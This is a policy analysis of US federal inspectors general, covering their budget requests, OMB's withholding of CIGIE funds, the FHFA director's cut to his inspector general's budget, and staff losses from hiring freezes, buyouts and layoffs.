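It is harder to tell how much of the cut this would reverse. The White House put the net reduction at nearly $22 million, but the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* cautions that the department's request uses a full year of the 2026 continuing resolution as its baseline rather than the 2026 appropriations act. The website Legis1 reports a cut of $36 million, or 15.3%, without naming a baseline. Those figures imply that the President proposed about $199 million. If so, the House bill would provide about $28 million more.

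### Whether disclosure is the reason

Congress may restore money to inspectors general because it sees their requests, or for reasons unrelated to disclosure. There are decent arguments for both explanations, but the unrelated reasons seem to explain more of what happened.

Disclosure does make useful facts public. Piper quoted the Transportation IG's comment in his analysis, and Lett and Edwards then cited that analysis when they argued against the cuts. An appropriations committee member who already wants to help an IG can use the published request as a funding target and ask about it at a hearing without relying on leaked documents.

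But Congress also protected IGs without the rule. In 2007, for example, the House voted to give the General Services Administration's IG more money than the agency had requested. Congress also rejected many of the President's proposed large cuts to agencies in fiscal 2026, according to Government Executive's *Inspectors general targeted for funding cuts in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026). If Congress was rejecting large cuts in general, the survival of IG budgets is weak evidence that published requests protected them.

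Lett and Edwards estimate that IG spending was fairly stable after inflation from 2010 until the recent decline. This would be expected if disclosure worked, but also if Congress mostly renewed last year's budget. Their series starts after the rule took effect, so there is no earlier period to compare. A better test would compare the 11 IGs whose requests appeared in the fiscal 2019 budget with the 16 whose requests did not, looking at what Congress gave each group relative to the President's proposal. Even that could mislead if the offices that published their requests also had more support in Congress.

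There is little sign that the rule also works earlier in the process, by making OMB reluctant to propose a cut that it will have to reveal. In fiscal 2019 the President proposed less than the IG had requested in nine of the 11 cases where his budget disclosed the request. For fiscal 2027 he proposed a 12% cut from the enacted level for the Postal Service IG, whose request was public, and a 4% cut for the Veterans Affairs IG, whose request was not in the office's justification. The Justice IG, whose justification also omitted the request, would lose 28%. Five offices are too few to establish a pattern, but disclosure evidently does not deter OMB much.

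### What a dollar of oversight returns

Supporters of IGs often argue that cutting IG budgets loses money. The Project on Government Oversight told Government Executive that each dollar spent on IGs in fiscal 2024 yielded $18. The Transportation IG claims an average return of $17 to $1 for fiscal 2021 to 2025, and the Veterans Affairs IG claims $21 to $1 for fiscal 2020 to 2024. Lett and Edwards compare $65 billion of "potential savings" in 2025 with IG budgets of $3.9 billion, a ratio of nearly $17 to $1.

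Much of this is money the government might save. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General counts fines, restitution and recovered payments, but it also counts the savings it recommended and the funds it said the department could put to better use. The total in CIGIE's *Annual Report to the President and Congress* for fiscal 2018 similarly reflects the full monetary amount of the IGs' recommendations, according to a footnote. An agency may reject a recommendation, or accept it and save less than the auditors expected. Lett and Edwards call the return good "if most of those savings are realized".

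The ratios are also averages, while a budget decision depends on how much the next dollar would save or the last dollar did save. A high average can include audits that weren't worth their cost. Suppose an office carries out ten audits that cost $1 million each and together identify $170 million in savings, a ratio of 17 to 1. If the worst audit found only $400,000, taxpayers would have been better off without it.

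The law requires IGs to carry out certain audits every year, whether or not these find much. An office short of money therefore tends to drop its optional audits, which it would have chosen because the risk of fraud or waste looked high. As a result, a budget cut may remove work that is worth more per dollar than the office's average.

Something like this happened at AmeriCorps, whose IG had a regular appropriation of $7.6 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. In 2024 the office identified $10.3 million in fraud, waste, questionable spending and funds that the agency could use better. In 2025 it identified $1.3 million, all of it through investigations. Ravas attributes the drop to a lack of auditors. Two auditor posts were vacant, and one of the two remaining auditors worked on the mandatory audits. The office did no risk-based grant audits and returned no grant money to the Treasury.

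The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. In 2024 the office also used pandemic relief money to pay contractors for most of its audits, so its total resources fell between the two years even though its appropriation did not. A single large finding can also change the annual total for an office this small. Even in the better year, it identified only about $1.35 for each dollar of its regular appropriation, far below the $17 or $18 that people quote for IGs as a whole.

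The ratio is a particularly poor measure of the Justice IG. From April to September 2025 the office reported $33.5 million in questioned costs and $4.5 million in recoveries, about half of what it costs to run for six months. Such figures are uneven, and in October one audit of prison re-entry contracts questioned about $30 million. But over the past year or so the office also examined the death of a prisoner shortly after his release, the use of restraints in federal prisons, and how the FBI protects its staff and operations from surveillance. If it were judged only by dollars returned, the office would be a candidate for cuts. An IG who defends a budget by its financial return invites others to judge the office that way, and may favour work that produces large sums over work that matters more.

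### The case for restraint

An IG's request is an estimate by the person who would spend the money, and an IG loses nothing by asking for too much. Publication might even encourage this, because a bigger request makes any given budget look like a deeper cut. The recent requests in the table do not look wildly inflated. The Transportation and Postal Service IGs asked for 2% to 3% more than they had in 2026, and the AmeriCorps IG asked for 17% more, from a very low base. But because IGs could ask for too much, Congress has good reason to treat a request as evidence of what an office needs rather than an amount it is owed.

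Offices can also find real savings. The Treasury Department describes a $4.9 million cut to its IG, from a 2026 budget of $48.4 million, as "program efficiencies". It expects to save $3.6 million by eliminating 14 posts and $1.3 million by using data analysis tools more widely. Software may well be able to do some of what auditors used to do by hand. But the idea is not applied consistently. FedScoop reported that the administration would leave contracted data analysis at the Homeland Security IG to fewer federal staff.

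Claims of efficiency deserve as much scrutiny as claims of need. The VA Office of Inspector General has budgeted for a hotline workload that it has already exceeded. The office states that $284 million will let the hotline deal promptly with its historic average of 35,000 contacts a year. But the same document records 40,000 contacts by early September 2025, 27% more than in the same months of 2024, and a backlog of just over 10,000 unread contacts.

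Critics of a bigger budget could also point to unspent money, though it is a poor substitute for annual funding. The Transportation IG expects to start fiscal 2027 with $18.2 million left from the 2021 infrastructure law, more than the $11.7 million OMB cut from its request, and plans to use only $2.8 million of it that year. The Justice IG expects to carry over $21.8 million. Appropriators can fairly ask about these balances, but Congress provided the infrastructure money as a supplement to the Transportation IG's regular budget, and most of what the Justice IG carried into fiscal 2026 was for oversight of the Crime Victims Fund. An office that used such a balance to pay its permanent auditors would face the same shortfall when the money ran out a year or two later.

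The administration has made a different complaint, that IGs have become "corrupt, partisan" and have in some cases lied to the public. Some IGs have behaved badly, as the NASA case before the 2008 Act showed. But that is a reason to investigate or replace particular people, since a smaller budget leaves a bad IG in place. Mark Lee Greenblatt, whom the President had dismissed as Interior's IG, told Government Executive that an administration trying to fight fraud should be giving IGs more money. He is hardly a neutral witness, but the administration has declared a "war on fraud" and has not explained why fewer people should be looking for fraud.

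## Money withheld after the request

Congress has kept most IG budgets close to the previous year's level, whatever the President proposed. But an IG cannot hire anyone until the money reaches the office, and other officials control its release. In autumn 2025 OMB refused to release money to the council that serves the federal IGs. A year later the head of a housing regulator gave its IG about a third of what the office had requested. Neither decision needed a vote in Congress or resulted from a fault in the request.

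### The council's money

In late September 2025, days before fiscal 2026 began, OMB told CIGIE that it would not apportion money for the council's operations. CIGIE provides shared services to IG offices and does not audit a department itself. It trains IG staff, runs the public archive of IG reports at Oversight.gov, and hosts the websites of many IG offices.

The IGs' offices had already paid for these services through the council's fund. In a letter to OMB's director, Russell Vought, the House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) put the withheld amount at $28 million or more. The council could not use this money because the Antideficiency Act bars federal officials from spending more than OMB has apportioned, and those who do so knowingly can lose their jobs or face prosecution. OMB could therefore stop the council's work without taking the money back, simply by not apportioning it.

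On 1 October Oversight.gov and many of the hosted sites went offline. They displayed a one-line notice attributing the outage to "a lack of apportionment of funds". At least 15 sites were missing, according to one news report that day, while the House Democrats wrote of dozens. The Democrats listed 28 IGs' offices that relied on the council's technical support, including those at Justice, Veterans Affairs and AmeriCorps. Some offices put up basic replacement sites, but these lacked past reports and gave whistleblowers fewer ways to send information confidentially.

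The government shut down on the same day because Congress had not passed its spending bills, but two senior Republican senators had already written to Vought, on 29 September, that Congress had appropriated the council's money for fiscal 2026. Susan Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and Charles Grassley, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, wrote that any harm would be "solely due to OMB's decision" (Office of Senator Grassley, 2025).

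The senators also objected that OMB had not apportioned money for the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a part of CIGIE that uses a data analysis platform to look for fraud in emergency spending. The committee is more like an IG's office than the rest of CIGIE is, because it does oversight work itself. Earlier that year Congress had extended its life, widened its remit and given it another $88 million. Its case shows that an overseer can have recent support from Congress and still be left waiting for OMB to release its money.

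Neither letter alleges that OMB withheld an individual IG's own appropriation. That limits what the case can show about IGs' offices, although OMB could use the same power against an establishment IG. The case does show that an office can receive its full budget and still lose capacity if it depends on a service whose funding OMB controls. Sharing a website host saves money, especially for a small office with no technical staff, but it also allows a single OMB decision to take many offices' websites offline.

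### OMB's reasons and the partial release

OMB publicly explained the decision by citing the administration's complaint that IGs had become corrupt and partisan, but its staff indicated to Collins and Grassley that the decision might be part of a review of the council and the pandemic committee. After a review, OMB would release the money or propose changes. If the reason is a general accusation against IGs, the council cannot tell what it would have to do to get its money.

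The senators answered that OMB could review the two bodies while they kept working. This seems right, because OMB could have taken the milder step of apportioning a few months' money and attaching conditions to the rest. OMB eventually did something similar and released about $4.3 million to keep the council running until 30 January 2026. That was about 15% of the $28 million, for a period ending a third of the way through the fiscal year. Such limited, short-term funding makes it hard to plan training courses or sign a hosting contract.

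The council continued operating after the January deadline. In September 2026 it was still training IG staff, organising reviews of their work and running Oversight.gov, according to *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026), an article by American Oversight, a watchdog group that opposes the bill. The House oversight committee had approved the bill, H.R. 9725, which would move the council's duties to OMB, shortly before the August recess. The House had not scheduled a vote on it by 24 September.

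Supporters of the bill criticize how the council investigates allegations against IGs, citing a GAO report, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. The council's Integrity Committee, which handles these allegations, routinely missed its 150-day legal deadline and failed to send Congress required updates, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE Following GAO Report*. GAO also found poor screening of complaints, weak records of costs, and some final reports that did not accurately reflect investigators' conclusions.

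These findings are a good reason to reform the Integrity Committee or give its work to someone else, but a much weaker reason to move training, peer review and website hosting to OMB. American Oversight points out that OMB has little expertise in most of an IG's work, including law enforcement. The council has also warned Congress about threats to IGs' independence, and in January 2025 its chair sent a letter objecting that the President's removals of IGs did not meet the legal requirements. An office inside the White House would be less likely to send such a letter. If OMB ran the services itself, it could also cut them without having to withhold money from a separate body.

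### What impoundment law offers

The executive branch "impounds" money when it withholds what Congress has appropriated. Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 after President Nixon refused to spend large sums on programmes he opposed. The Act gives a President two lawful ways to impound money.

The President can propose a rescission to cancel the money and withhold it for 45 days of congressional session. If Congress has not passed a bill to cancel the money by then, the President must release it. The President can also defer spending within the fiscal year, but only to provide for contingencies, to make savings through greater efficiency or changed requirements, or because another law specifically allows the delay. In either case, the President must send Congress a message giving the amount, the reasons and the legal authority.

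The CIGIE decision is hard to fit into these rules. Disagreement with what a body does is not among the three reasons for a deferral, and Collins and Grassley quoted OMB as calling its action a "policy decision". Neither their letter nor the House Democrats' mentions a message from the President, and both groups of lawmakers asked OMB what legal authority it had.

OMB's better argument would be that it was only taking time to review the council before it spent more. GAO accepts that some delays are "programmatic", meaning that an agency is trying to carry out a programme but has run into practical obstacles. An agency that postpones a grant round because it has too few applicants, for example, has not impounded anything. But OMB's own decision caused this delay, since the council had existed for 17 years and was ready to spend the money on staff it already employed. OMB could also have claimed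 that its review would produce savings, but the Act would then have required a message to Congress.

Even if OMB broke the law, the council had no quick way to enforce it. The Act assigns enforcement to the head of GAO, who can report an impoundment that the President has not disclosed and can sue for the release of the money. Before suing, GAO must notify Congress and wait 25 days of congressional session, but the council's websites went offline within about a week of OMB's decision. GAO brought only one such suit in the Act's first half-century, over housing money in 1975, and the case ended after the administration released the funds.

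Other people may not be able to sue under the Act at all. On 26 September 2025, the Supreme Court issued an interim order in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, a dispute over foreign aid. The Court found that the government had sufficiently shown, at that early stage, that the Act barred the aid groups from suing over the withheld money under the general law on challenging agency decisions. The order did not settle the question, but it made such suits look less promising. An IG's office would also have difficulty suing because the Justice Department conducts most of the federal government's litigation and would be reluctant to sue the White House on the office's behalf.

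Courts have been more useful in making OMB's decisions public. Since 2022, federal law has required OMB to post its apportionments on a website. OMB took the website down in March 2025 and restored it that August, after CREW and another nonprofit won a lawsuit. Congress and the public can use it to find conditions that OMB has attached to an IG's money. It is less helpful when OMB has not apportioned anything, because there may be no document to post.

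### A regulator's power over its inspector general's budget

The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) supervises Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy home loans from lenders, and the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks. It charges these institutions an assessment instead of relying on annual appropriations from Congress, and it pays for its IG's office out of the proceeds. In fiscal 2025 it collected $424.8 million, including $58.5 million for the IG's office, according to the trade publication HousingWire.

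Each year the IG's office sends FHFA a request, and FHFA transfers money to the office. For fiscal 2027 the office asked for $57.6 million, slightly less than its share of the 2025 assessments. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, gave it $20 million. The request appears in a letter of 1 October 2026 from all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), who were responding to a notice the IG's office had sent Congress the day before.

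James Hodge, the official performing the IG's duties, wrote that notice on the last day of fiscal 2026 to the leaders of both parties on four congressional committees. He wrote that the office would have to cut its staff by 70% to 80% and would stop "essentially all criminal investigations". That cut is deeper than the 65% gap between the request and the amount given, which may be because an office cannot shed some of its costs quickly and layoffs themselves cost money.

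According to the magazine Mother Jones, Hodge expected to lay off about 40 investigators, who mainly investigate mortgage fraud and other crimes involving the institutions that FHFA supervises. Hodge credited the office's criminal enforcement programme with more than 1,270 convictions and nearly $75 billion in "monetary results" since 2011. That sum is many times what the office cost over that period but, like the savings ratios that other IGs publish, it does not show how much another year of funding would recover.

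Hodge also wrote that before fiscal 2027 FHFA had transferred the office's money on time "without exception". The office thus had reliable funding for well over a decade without a firm guarantee of it. When a President proposes a cut to an IG who depends on appropriations, Congress normally has about eight months to respond before the fiscal year begins, but it had almost no time to respond to Hodge's notice. Members also could not fix the problem by changing a figure in a spending bill, since the office's money does not come from one. The 2008 disclosure rule helps an office like this much less, because the members who read its request do not set its budget.

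### Was the office too expensive?

Pulte defended the cut in a press release on 1 October, arguing that the IG's office cost more as a share of its agency's total spending than comparable offices at other agencies. Mother Jones reported that the release did not discuss how the loss of investigators would affect Pulte's campaign against mortgage fraud, and that FHFA's press office did not answer questions about it.

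His factual claim is plausible. The IG's $58.5 million was nearly 14% of what FHFA collected in fiscal 2025. At the Department of Homeland Security, the $227.1 million that the House's bill would give the IG is about 0.2% of the department's proposed budget. The institutions that pay FHFA's assessments are entitled to ask whether they are paying for more oversight than they need, and an IG's office should have to answer.

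But an agency's spending is a poor measure of how much work its IG has. FHFA is a small agency that supervises companies with trillions of dollars in assets, and the fraud its IG investigates mostly does not involve FHFA's own spending. If FHFA's IG received the same share of its agency's spending as the Homeland Security IG does in the House bill, it would get about $700,000 a year. Pulte presumably had smaller agencies in mind, but the result depends heavily on which agencies one chooses for comparison.

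The ratio also does not justify the $20 million figure. If the rest of FHFA's budget stayed at its 2025 level, the IG's share would fall to about 5%, still far above the share at Homeland Security. A stronger proposal for a cut would have identified work that the office could drop or that another body could do more cheaply, and given the office time to finish or hand over its criminal cases.

### The legal argument

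The senators called the cut unlawful. Under Title 12 of the U.S. Code, FHFA collects assessments "sufficient to provide for reasonable costs" and expenses of the agency, including those of the IG's office. The senators inferred from this that the director must give the office enough money to do its work. They demanded that Pulte provide at least the $57.6 million the office had requested.

The statute supports them less than their letter suggests. It directs FHFA to collect an amount "not exceeding" what is sufficient for its reasonable costs, which reads more naturally as a limit on what the agency may charge than as a minimum budget for its IG. The statute sets no figure or formula for the IG's budget. Even if it does require adequate funding, a court would probably not treat the IG's own estimate as the legal minimum.

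The senators' other argument looks stronger. Several federal laws require IGs to carry out particular reviews, and the letter cites those on information security, improper payments, privacy and government purchase cards. A director who leaves the IG too little money for these reviews is arguably preventing the office from doing what Congress has ordered. The strength of this argument depends on how much the required reviews cost. If the remaining 20% to 30% of the staff could complete them, Pulte could say that he had paid for all the work specifically required by law and had cut only optional work. The passages of Hodge's notice that the senators quote are mostly about criminal investigations, which would count as optional.

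Impoundment law does not help the IG much either. Title 12 exempts FHFA's assessments from apportionment and states that they are not to be treated as government funds or appropriated money. Congress gave several financial regulators this kind of freedom so that the White House could not use their budgets to control them. OMB therefore could not have withheld the IG's money the way it withheld CIGIE's. But the same exemption makes it hard to argue that Pulte impounded an appropriation, which leaves the IG dependent on FHFA for its money.

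### The investigation of the director

The IG's office had reason to look into the director's conduct. Pulte had urged the Justice Department to prosecute several officials, nearly all of them Democrats, over alleged inaccuracies in their mortgage applications. One was Letitia James, New York's attorney general. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, investigators at Fannie Mae, which Pulte also chairs, then received complaints that senior officials had improperly told staff to access the mortgage documents of James and others. The investigators took the matter to FHFA's IG's office, and the acting IG, Joe Allen, passed it to federal prosecutors, partly because it might have been relevant to James's defence.

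Allen then lost his post. The Journal reported that he was asked to step down. *Ranking Member Robert Garcia Demands Answers* (2025), from the House Oversight Committee Democrats, attributes the dismissal to the White House and cites reports that Pulte contributed to it. The administration also fired about a dozen officials from Fannie Mae's ethics and investigations unit around the same time.

It is less clear what the office was doing when Pulte cut its budget. Mother Jones wrote that the office was "reportedly" investigating him, but Talking Points Memo described the office's involvement as earlier. Both outlets were very critical of Pulte and treated the cut as suspicious. The sequence of events is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it, and the complaints about the mortgage documents do not prove misconduct.

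The arrangement is weak whatever Pulte's motive, because the director can decide how much money the office has to investigate the director. Pulte also chairs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which the office's investigators deal with and which pay part of the assessments. A director could use this power because he honestly thought the office wasteful or because he feared it, and Congress would struggle to tell which.

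GAO is harder for Pulte to stop because he does not control its budget. In December 2025, it confirmed that it had accepted a request from Democratic senators to examine whether he had abused his position, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Pulte Faces Federal Watchdog's Probe After His Fraud Accusations* (2025). That inquiry can continue if the IG's office shrinks, but it cannot replace the 40 criminal investigators, because GAO does not normally build criminal cases against people who defraud mortgage lenders.

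### The shared account at Amtrak

Offices that share an account with the body they audit have a similar problem. In 2009, Amtrak, the national passenger railway, and its IG disputed, among other things, the office's control of its own funds. The IG, Fred Weiderhold, had hired the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher to examine whether management was interfering with his office. The firm concluded that management's policies were impairing the office's independence. Weiderhold retired abruptly that June, at about the time he presented the report to Amtrak's leaders, and Senator Grassley made the findings public.

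A report from lawyers hired by one side of a dispute is not neutral, and an organisation may have sensible reasons to apply its ordinary purchasing and legal rules to all its staff. But those rules affect an auditor differently if managers can use them to delay a contract or refuse an expense during an audit, even without cutting the office's budget.

For fiscal 2010, Congress gave Amtrak's IG a separate appropriation. This reduced management's control over how much the office received, though it also made it depend on the annual budget process and on OMB. Most other IGs appointed by agency heads still share the agency's account and lack that protection.

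### Which safeguard was missing

| Case | Who could stop the money | Missing safeguard | Most direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIGIE, 2025 | OMB | Release by a fixed date without OMB's consent | Enforcement of impoundment law by GAO |
| FHFA, 2026 | The agency's director | A minimum amount that the director could not lower | A new law, or a court ruling on the director's duty to fund the office |
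| Amtrak, 2009 | The company's management | An account outside management's control | A separate appropriation |

A separate account would not have solved the problem at FHFA, because the director decided how much money would go into it. Congress could instead set a minimum in law, or have the supervised companies pay the IG's share directly to the IG. For CIGIE, a better safeguard would be to make the money available automatically if OMB has not apportioned it by a certain date. OMB could still ask Congress to cancel the money, but it could no longer keep the council from spending it by failing to act.

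One argument against making such rules too rigid is that IGs' offices can overspend like any other, which apportionment is meant to prevent. Another is that a regulator whose workload falls may have good reason to spend less on oversight. These concerns justify a process for changing an IG's budget during the year, with notice and a published reason, but the official under audit need not make the final decision.

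In both recent cases, senators objected publicly within days, but the objectors differed in how much influence they had. In the CIGIE case, they included the chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, who belonged to the President's party and had a say over OMB's own budget. OMB later released part of the money, though that does not prove her letter was the reason. The senators who wrote to Pulte were all in the minority. They could demand that he answer to Congress, but they needed Republican support to schedule a hearing or move a bill through their committee.

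Delay also favours whoever is withholding the money. An office can restore its website within days once the money is released, but an experienced investigator who is laid off will probably find another job, and a prosecutor may have to drop a case that nobody is working on. An IG who won in court after six months might recover the money but no longer have the staff to spend it well.

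## Staffing limits on offices that have the money

Congress has not cut funding for the cabinet departments' IGs on average since fiscal 2024, but their offices have lost many staff. Piper found that the average office shrank by 10% in the administration's first year, while Energy's shrank by 23% and the Treasury's by 30%. By 31 May 2026 the average office had 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026).

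Rising pay and benefits cannot explain the loss of almost a fifth of the staff in 17 months. Piper points out that the administration has more control over staff than over money. It cannot cut an appropriation without Congress, but it can lay people off, pay them to leave or keep posts empty on its own.

### How many people left

The published figures differ partly because they cover different offices and periods. FedScoop reported, from federal personnel data, that IGs' offices across the government had lost nearly 1,500 people since 2024, more than 110 of them at DHS. Government Executive (2026) cited a count by the nonprofit Public Citizen showing that overall staffing fell by about 12%.

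| Staff counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average cabinet department's IG office | Administration's first year | −10% |
| Average cabinet department's IG office | December 2024 to 31 May 2026 | −19% |
| All IGs' offices | Up to a report of March 2026 | About −12% |
| All IGs' offices | Since 2024 | Nearly 1,500 fewer people |

The cabinet averages appear to give every department equal weight, so a 31% loss at the Treasury's fairly small office counts as much as the same loss would at Health and Human Services. This makes them the better guide to what happened in a typical department. A count of all IG employees gives more weight to large offices and includes agencies outside the cabinet, so it is better for measuring how many auditors and investigators the government has lost.

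The rise from 10% to 19% may also exaggerate how fast staff left in 2026. Piper took the first figure from budget documents, which usually count full-time equivalents (FTEs) over a fiscal year. The second comes from personnel records for a single day. Someone who leaves at the end of June still counts as three quarters of an FTE for that fiscal year, but does not appear in a headcount taken in July. At the Treasury, the two measures give losses of 30% and 31%, so almost the whole loss came early. Even so, by May 2026 the average office had reached the size the administration had projected for the end of fiscal 2027, 16 months later.

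### What an inspector general may decide

Section 406 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code lets an inspector general (IG) "select, appoint, and employ" the staff the office needs. The IG may also hire consultants by the day and, within limits set by appropriations acts, pay outsiders for audits and studies.

An IG can hire staff but must follow the same civil service rules on appointments, job grades and pay as other agencies. The Office of Personnel Management, whose director the President appoints, administers most of these rules. A government-wide restriction on hiring can therefore apply to an IG's office even if the agency head does not want to interfere.

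For some purposes, including buyouts, early retirement, the rehiring of retired staff and senior executive posts, the law treats each IG's office as a separate agency and the IG as its head. An IG does not have an agency head's powers over layoffs or ordinary hiring.

### The hiring freeze

President Trump froze federal civilian hiring on 20 January 2025 and in July extended the freeze to 15 October. Under OPM's *Frequently Asked Questions Extended Federal Civilian Hiring Freeze*, no agency could fill a vacant post or create a new one without an exemption. The freeze applied regardless of how an agency was funded, so an IG funded by fees or a trust fund was not exempt on that basis. Agencies also could not use contractors to get around the freeze.

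The guidance gave cabinet departments an easier way to hire than it gave their IGs. A secretary, a chief of staff or another presidential appointee could approve a hire in writing, send OPM a copy of the approval and proceed one business day later. An IG had to work with OPM to determine which of the office's positions counted as national security or public safety, and to seek any other exemption.

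Sending IGs to OPM kept the secretary from vetoing their hires, but the government had found a better way to do this in the 2017 hiring freeze. That year's guidance counted IGs as agency leaders, according to Defense One's *CIA, ODNI Get Exemption from Trump's Hiring Freeze* (2017). They could decide for themselves which posts qualified for an exemption, after consulting OPM and OMB.

An IG would have had difficulty refusing to comply with the 2025 hiring freeze. The IG could argue that a presidential memorandum cannot override a power that Congress granted by statute. The freeze exempted hires "required by applicable law", but section 406 only permits an IG to hire. The IG would also have needed someone to process the appointment, often the agency's own personnel office. The President can also dismiss most of the IGs who might have tried.

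On 15 October 2025 the President replaced the freeze with a permanent system of approvals, which Government Executive (2025) described as effectively an indefinite extension. Each agency had to follow an annual staffing plan and set up a committee of senior leaders to approve all hiring. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) said the plans would direct new career appointments to the most "mission-critical" areas. According to OPM's *Guidance on Executive Order 14356 Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring*, a committee should have five to nine members, most of them political appointees.

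If IGs had to use these committees, a department's leaders would vote on whether its IG could hire another auditor. A footnote in the guidance points to a separate staffing review for IG hiring, which OMB and OPM would develop. That would keep the department's leaders out of the decision but give more power to OMB, which already lowers IGs' budget requests and controls the release of their money. An IG who persuaded Congress to reject a cut OMB had proposed might then need OMB's approval to spend the money on staff.

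A President has good reasons to control hiring across the government, and a freeze would achieve little if every office head could claim an exemption. But Congress has already limited the cost of IG hiring by setting an appropriation. The President could exempt any IG hire that fits within that appropriation and still control the size of the departments.

### Departure schemes

The administration also encouraged people to leave. Its deferred resignation programme let employees agree to resign and, in most cases, stop working while staying on the payroll until 30 September 2025. At least 75,000 people across the government accepted.

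House Oversight Democrats (2025) asked IGs' offices about the effects and quoted some of the replies in a letter to DHS. Education's office had lost 20% of its staff since the start of fiscal 2024, through the programme, early retirement, buyouts and other departures. Its staffing was the lowest on record, and it had fewer auditors than at any time in decades. The Treasury's office expected to have 31% fewer staff than in 2024. In March 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency's office had not yet reported delays but feared them if the freeze, the resignations and possible layoffs continued.

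These figures came from the offices themselves, although the Democrats wrote the letter to criticise the administration. The Treasury's estimate also proved accurate, since personnel data a year later showed a 31% loss.

An IG has some control over an ordinary buyout because the IG decides whether to seek authority to offer one. Under the deferred resignation programme, however, OPM made the offer directly to employees across the government. Agencies could exclude some posts, but it is less clear that an IG could do so without the department's agreement. The hiring freeze then made it hard to replace auditors who had accepted.

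Such a programme also lets employees, rather than the office, choose who goes, so an office that loses a fifth of its staff may lose more than a fifth of its capacity. Experienced auditors, several of them senior, were the largest group to leave the Education IG's office, which described the leadership of its technology services as "decimated".

### Layoffs

The Federal Housing Finance Agency's IG expected layoffs in 2026 because of a lack of money, but an agency may also lay people off because of a reorganisation or a limit on staff numbers. In a federal layoff, or "reduction in force", the agency ranks employees in similar jobs within a "competitive area", and the lowest-ranked lose their jobs first. The area's boundaries matter because a displaced employee may be able to take the job of someone ranked lower within it.

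Before September 2026, an agency had to give its IG's office a separate competitive area for layoffs, as OPM's *RIF Competitive Areas* explains. Only the office's own employees competed in that area, according to the text of the rule on the legal website FindLaw. A department that closed a grants division therefore could not move the division's surplus staff into auditors' jobs in the IG's office.

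New reduction-in-force rules took effect on 2 September 2026. In *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, OPM's director, Kupor (2026), told agencies that they could define competitive areas by geography or by units on the agency's organisation chart. The agency head, or a delegate at headquarters, approves the boundaries and may combine several units. Kupor does not mention IGs' offices in the list of main changes, and it is unclear whether they keep their separate areas. If they do not, an agency head could combine an IG's office with other units, and employees from those units could displace lower-ranked auditors whose jobs they were qualified to do.

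OPM's guidance forbids agencies from drawing boundaries to target particular employees, and OPM must approve any material change an agency makes to a boundary in the 90 days before it sends layoff notices. But an employee who thinks the agency broke the rules now generally appeals to OPM. Under the old rules, the appeal went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency that hears federal employees' cases.

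Under the new rules, an agency can also lay off employees who are still on initial probation without ranking them against anyone. An IG who rebuilt an office after the losses of 2025 might have many auditors on probation.

An IG probably could not refuse to take part in a layoff, because the law does not treat the IG as an agency head for this purpose. The IG's power to choose staff provides some protection. A separate account also removes one motive for a layoff, because the department generally cannot spend the savings on itself.

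### Senior posts and security clearances

An IG can choose a new assistant IG, but an OPM review board must certify the qualifications of anyone joining the career senior executive service. During the freeze, an office could send the board a candidate only if the post had an exemption. Many recruitments that had not reached OPM before 20 January 2025 had to start again. A delay in filling a senior post can do more harm than a junior vacancy, since senior staff choose which audits to open and also approve the results.

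The IG for the intelligence community has stronger powers over staff. By law this IG has the final say on candidates for jobs in the office and appoints its legal counsel. According to a letter from House Oversight Democrats, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence put the IG's acting general counsel on involuntary leave in May 2025, while she was working on a dispute about the IG's independence. It also placed a senior adviser in the IG's office who reportedly answered to the director. CIGIE told the committee that this created "significant independence issues". The letter gives only one side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, the IG's legal power over appointments did not stop the agency from removing a key member of the IG's staff from work.

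Security clearances create a similar weakness. An auditor needs one to read classified records, and the agency under audit often grants it or can suspend it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. An IG can object to such a decision but usually cannot issue the clearance.

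### Services and records the agency controls

Section 406 requires the agency to provide office space, equipment, supplies and communications, but it does not mention payroll, recruitment or purchasing. Many small offices rely on their agencies for these services and have to find the money to replace any that the agency withdraws. AmeriCorps, for example, decided to withdraw purchasing services.

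Auditors also need the agency's records. The law gives them timely access, but if someone unreasonably refuses, the IG's remedy under section 406 is to report the refusal to the agency head, who may have ordered it. DHS delayed or denied its IG's requests more than 20 times over six months in 2025, sometimes citing "management preference", according to the news outlet NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. FedScoop reported that when the IG took such complaints to Congress, the department's general counsel wrote that he regarded notices of this kind as bad faith. Auditors are still paid while they wait for records, so obstruction can reduce an office's output even when every post is full.

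### Fewer reports

The AmeriCorps IG reported dropping audits for lack of auditors, but that is only one small office. The Partnership for Public Service looked for a wider pattern by counting the reports that cabinet departments' IGs listed in their semiannual reports to Congress.

From October 2025 to March 2026, the average office issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports than its average for 2020 to 2024. NOTUS describes the baseline as the same months of those years, which would account for seasonal differences. Eleven offices issued fewer audit reports and two issued more. Eight of the 11 offices compared on investigative reports issued fewer.

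The offices that lost the largest shares of their staff also had the steepest falls in investigative reports:

| Department | Change in staff since December 2024 | Change in investigative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | −31% | −55% |
| Education | −28% | −54% |
| Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | −25% | −59% |

The Partnership argues that an office short of staff drops its investigations first, because most of them are optional. This would explain why investigative reports fell about twice as much as staff. It fits Education less well, since that office's audit reports fell even more, by 66%. Three offices are also too few to separate the effect of staffing from other causes.

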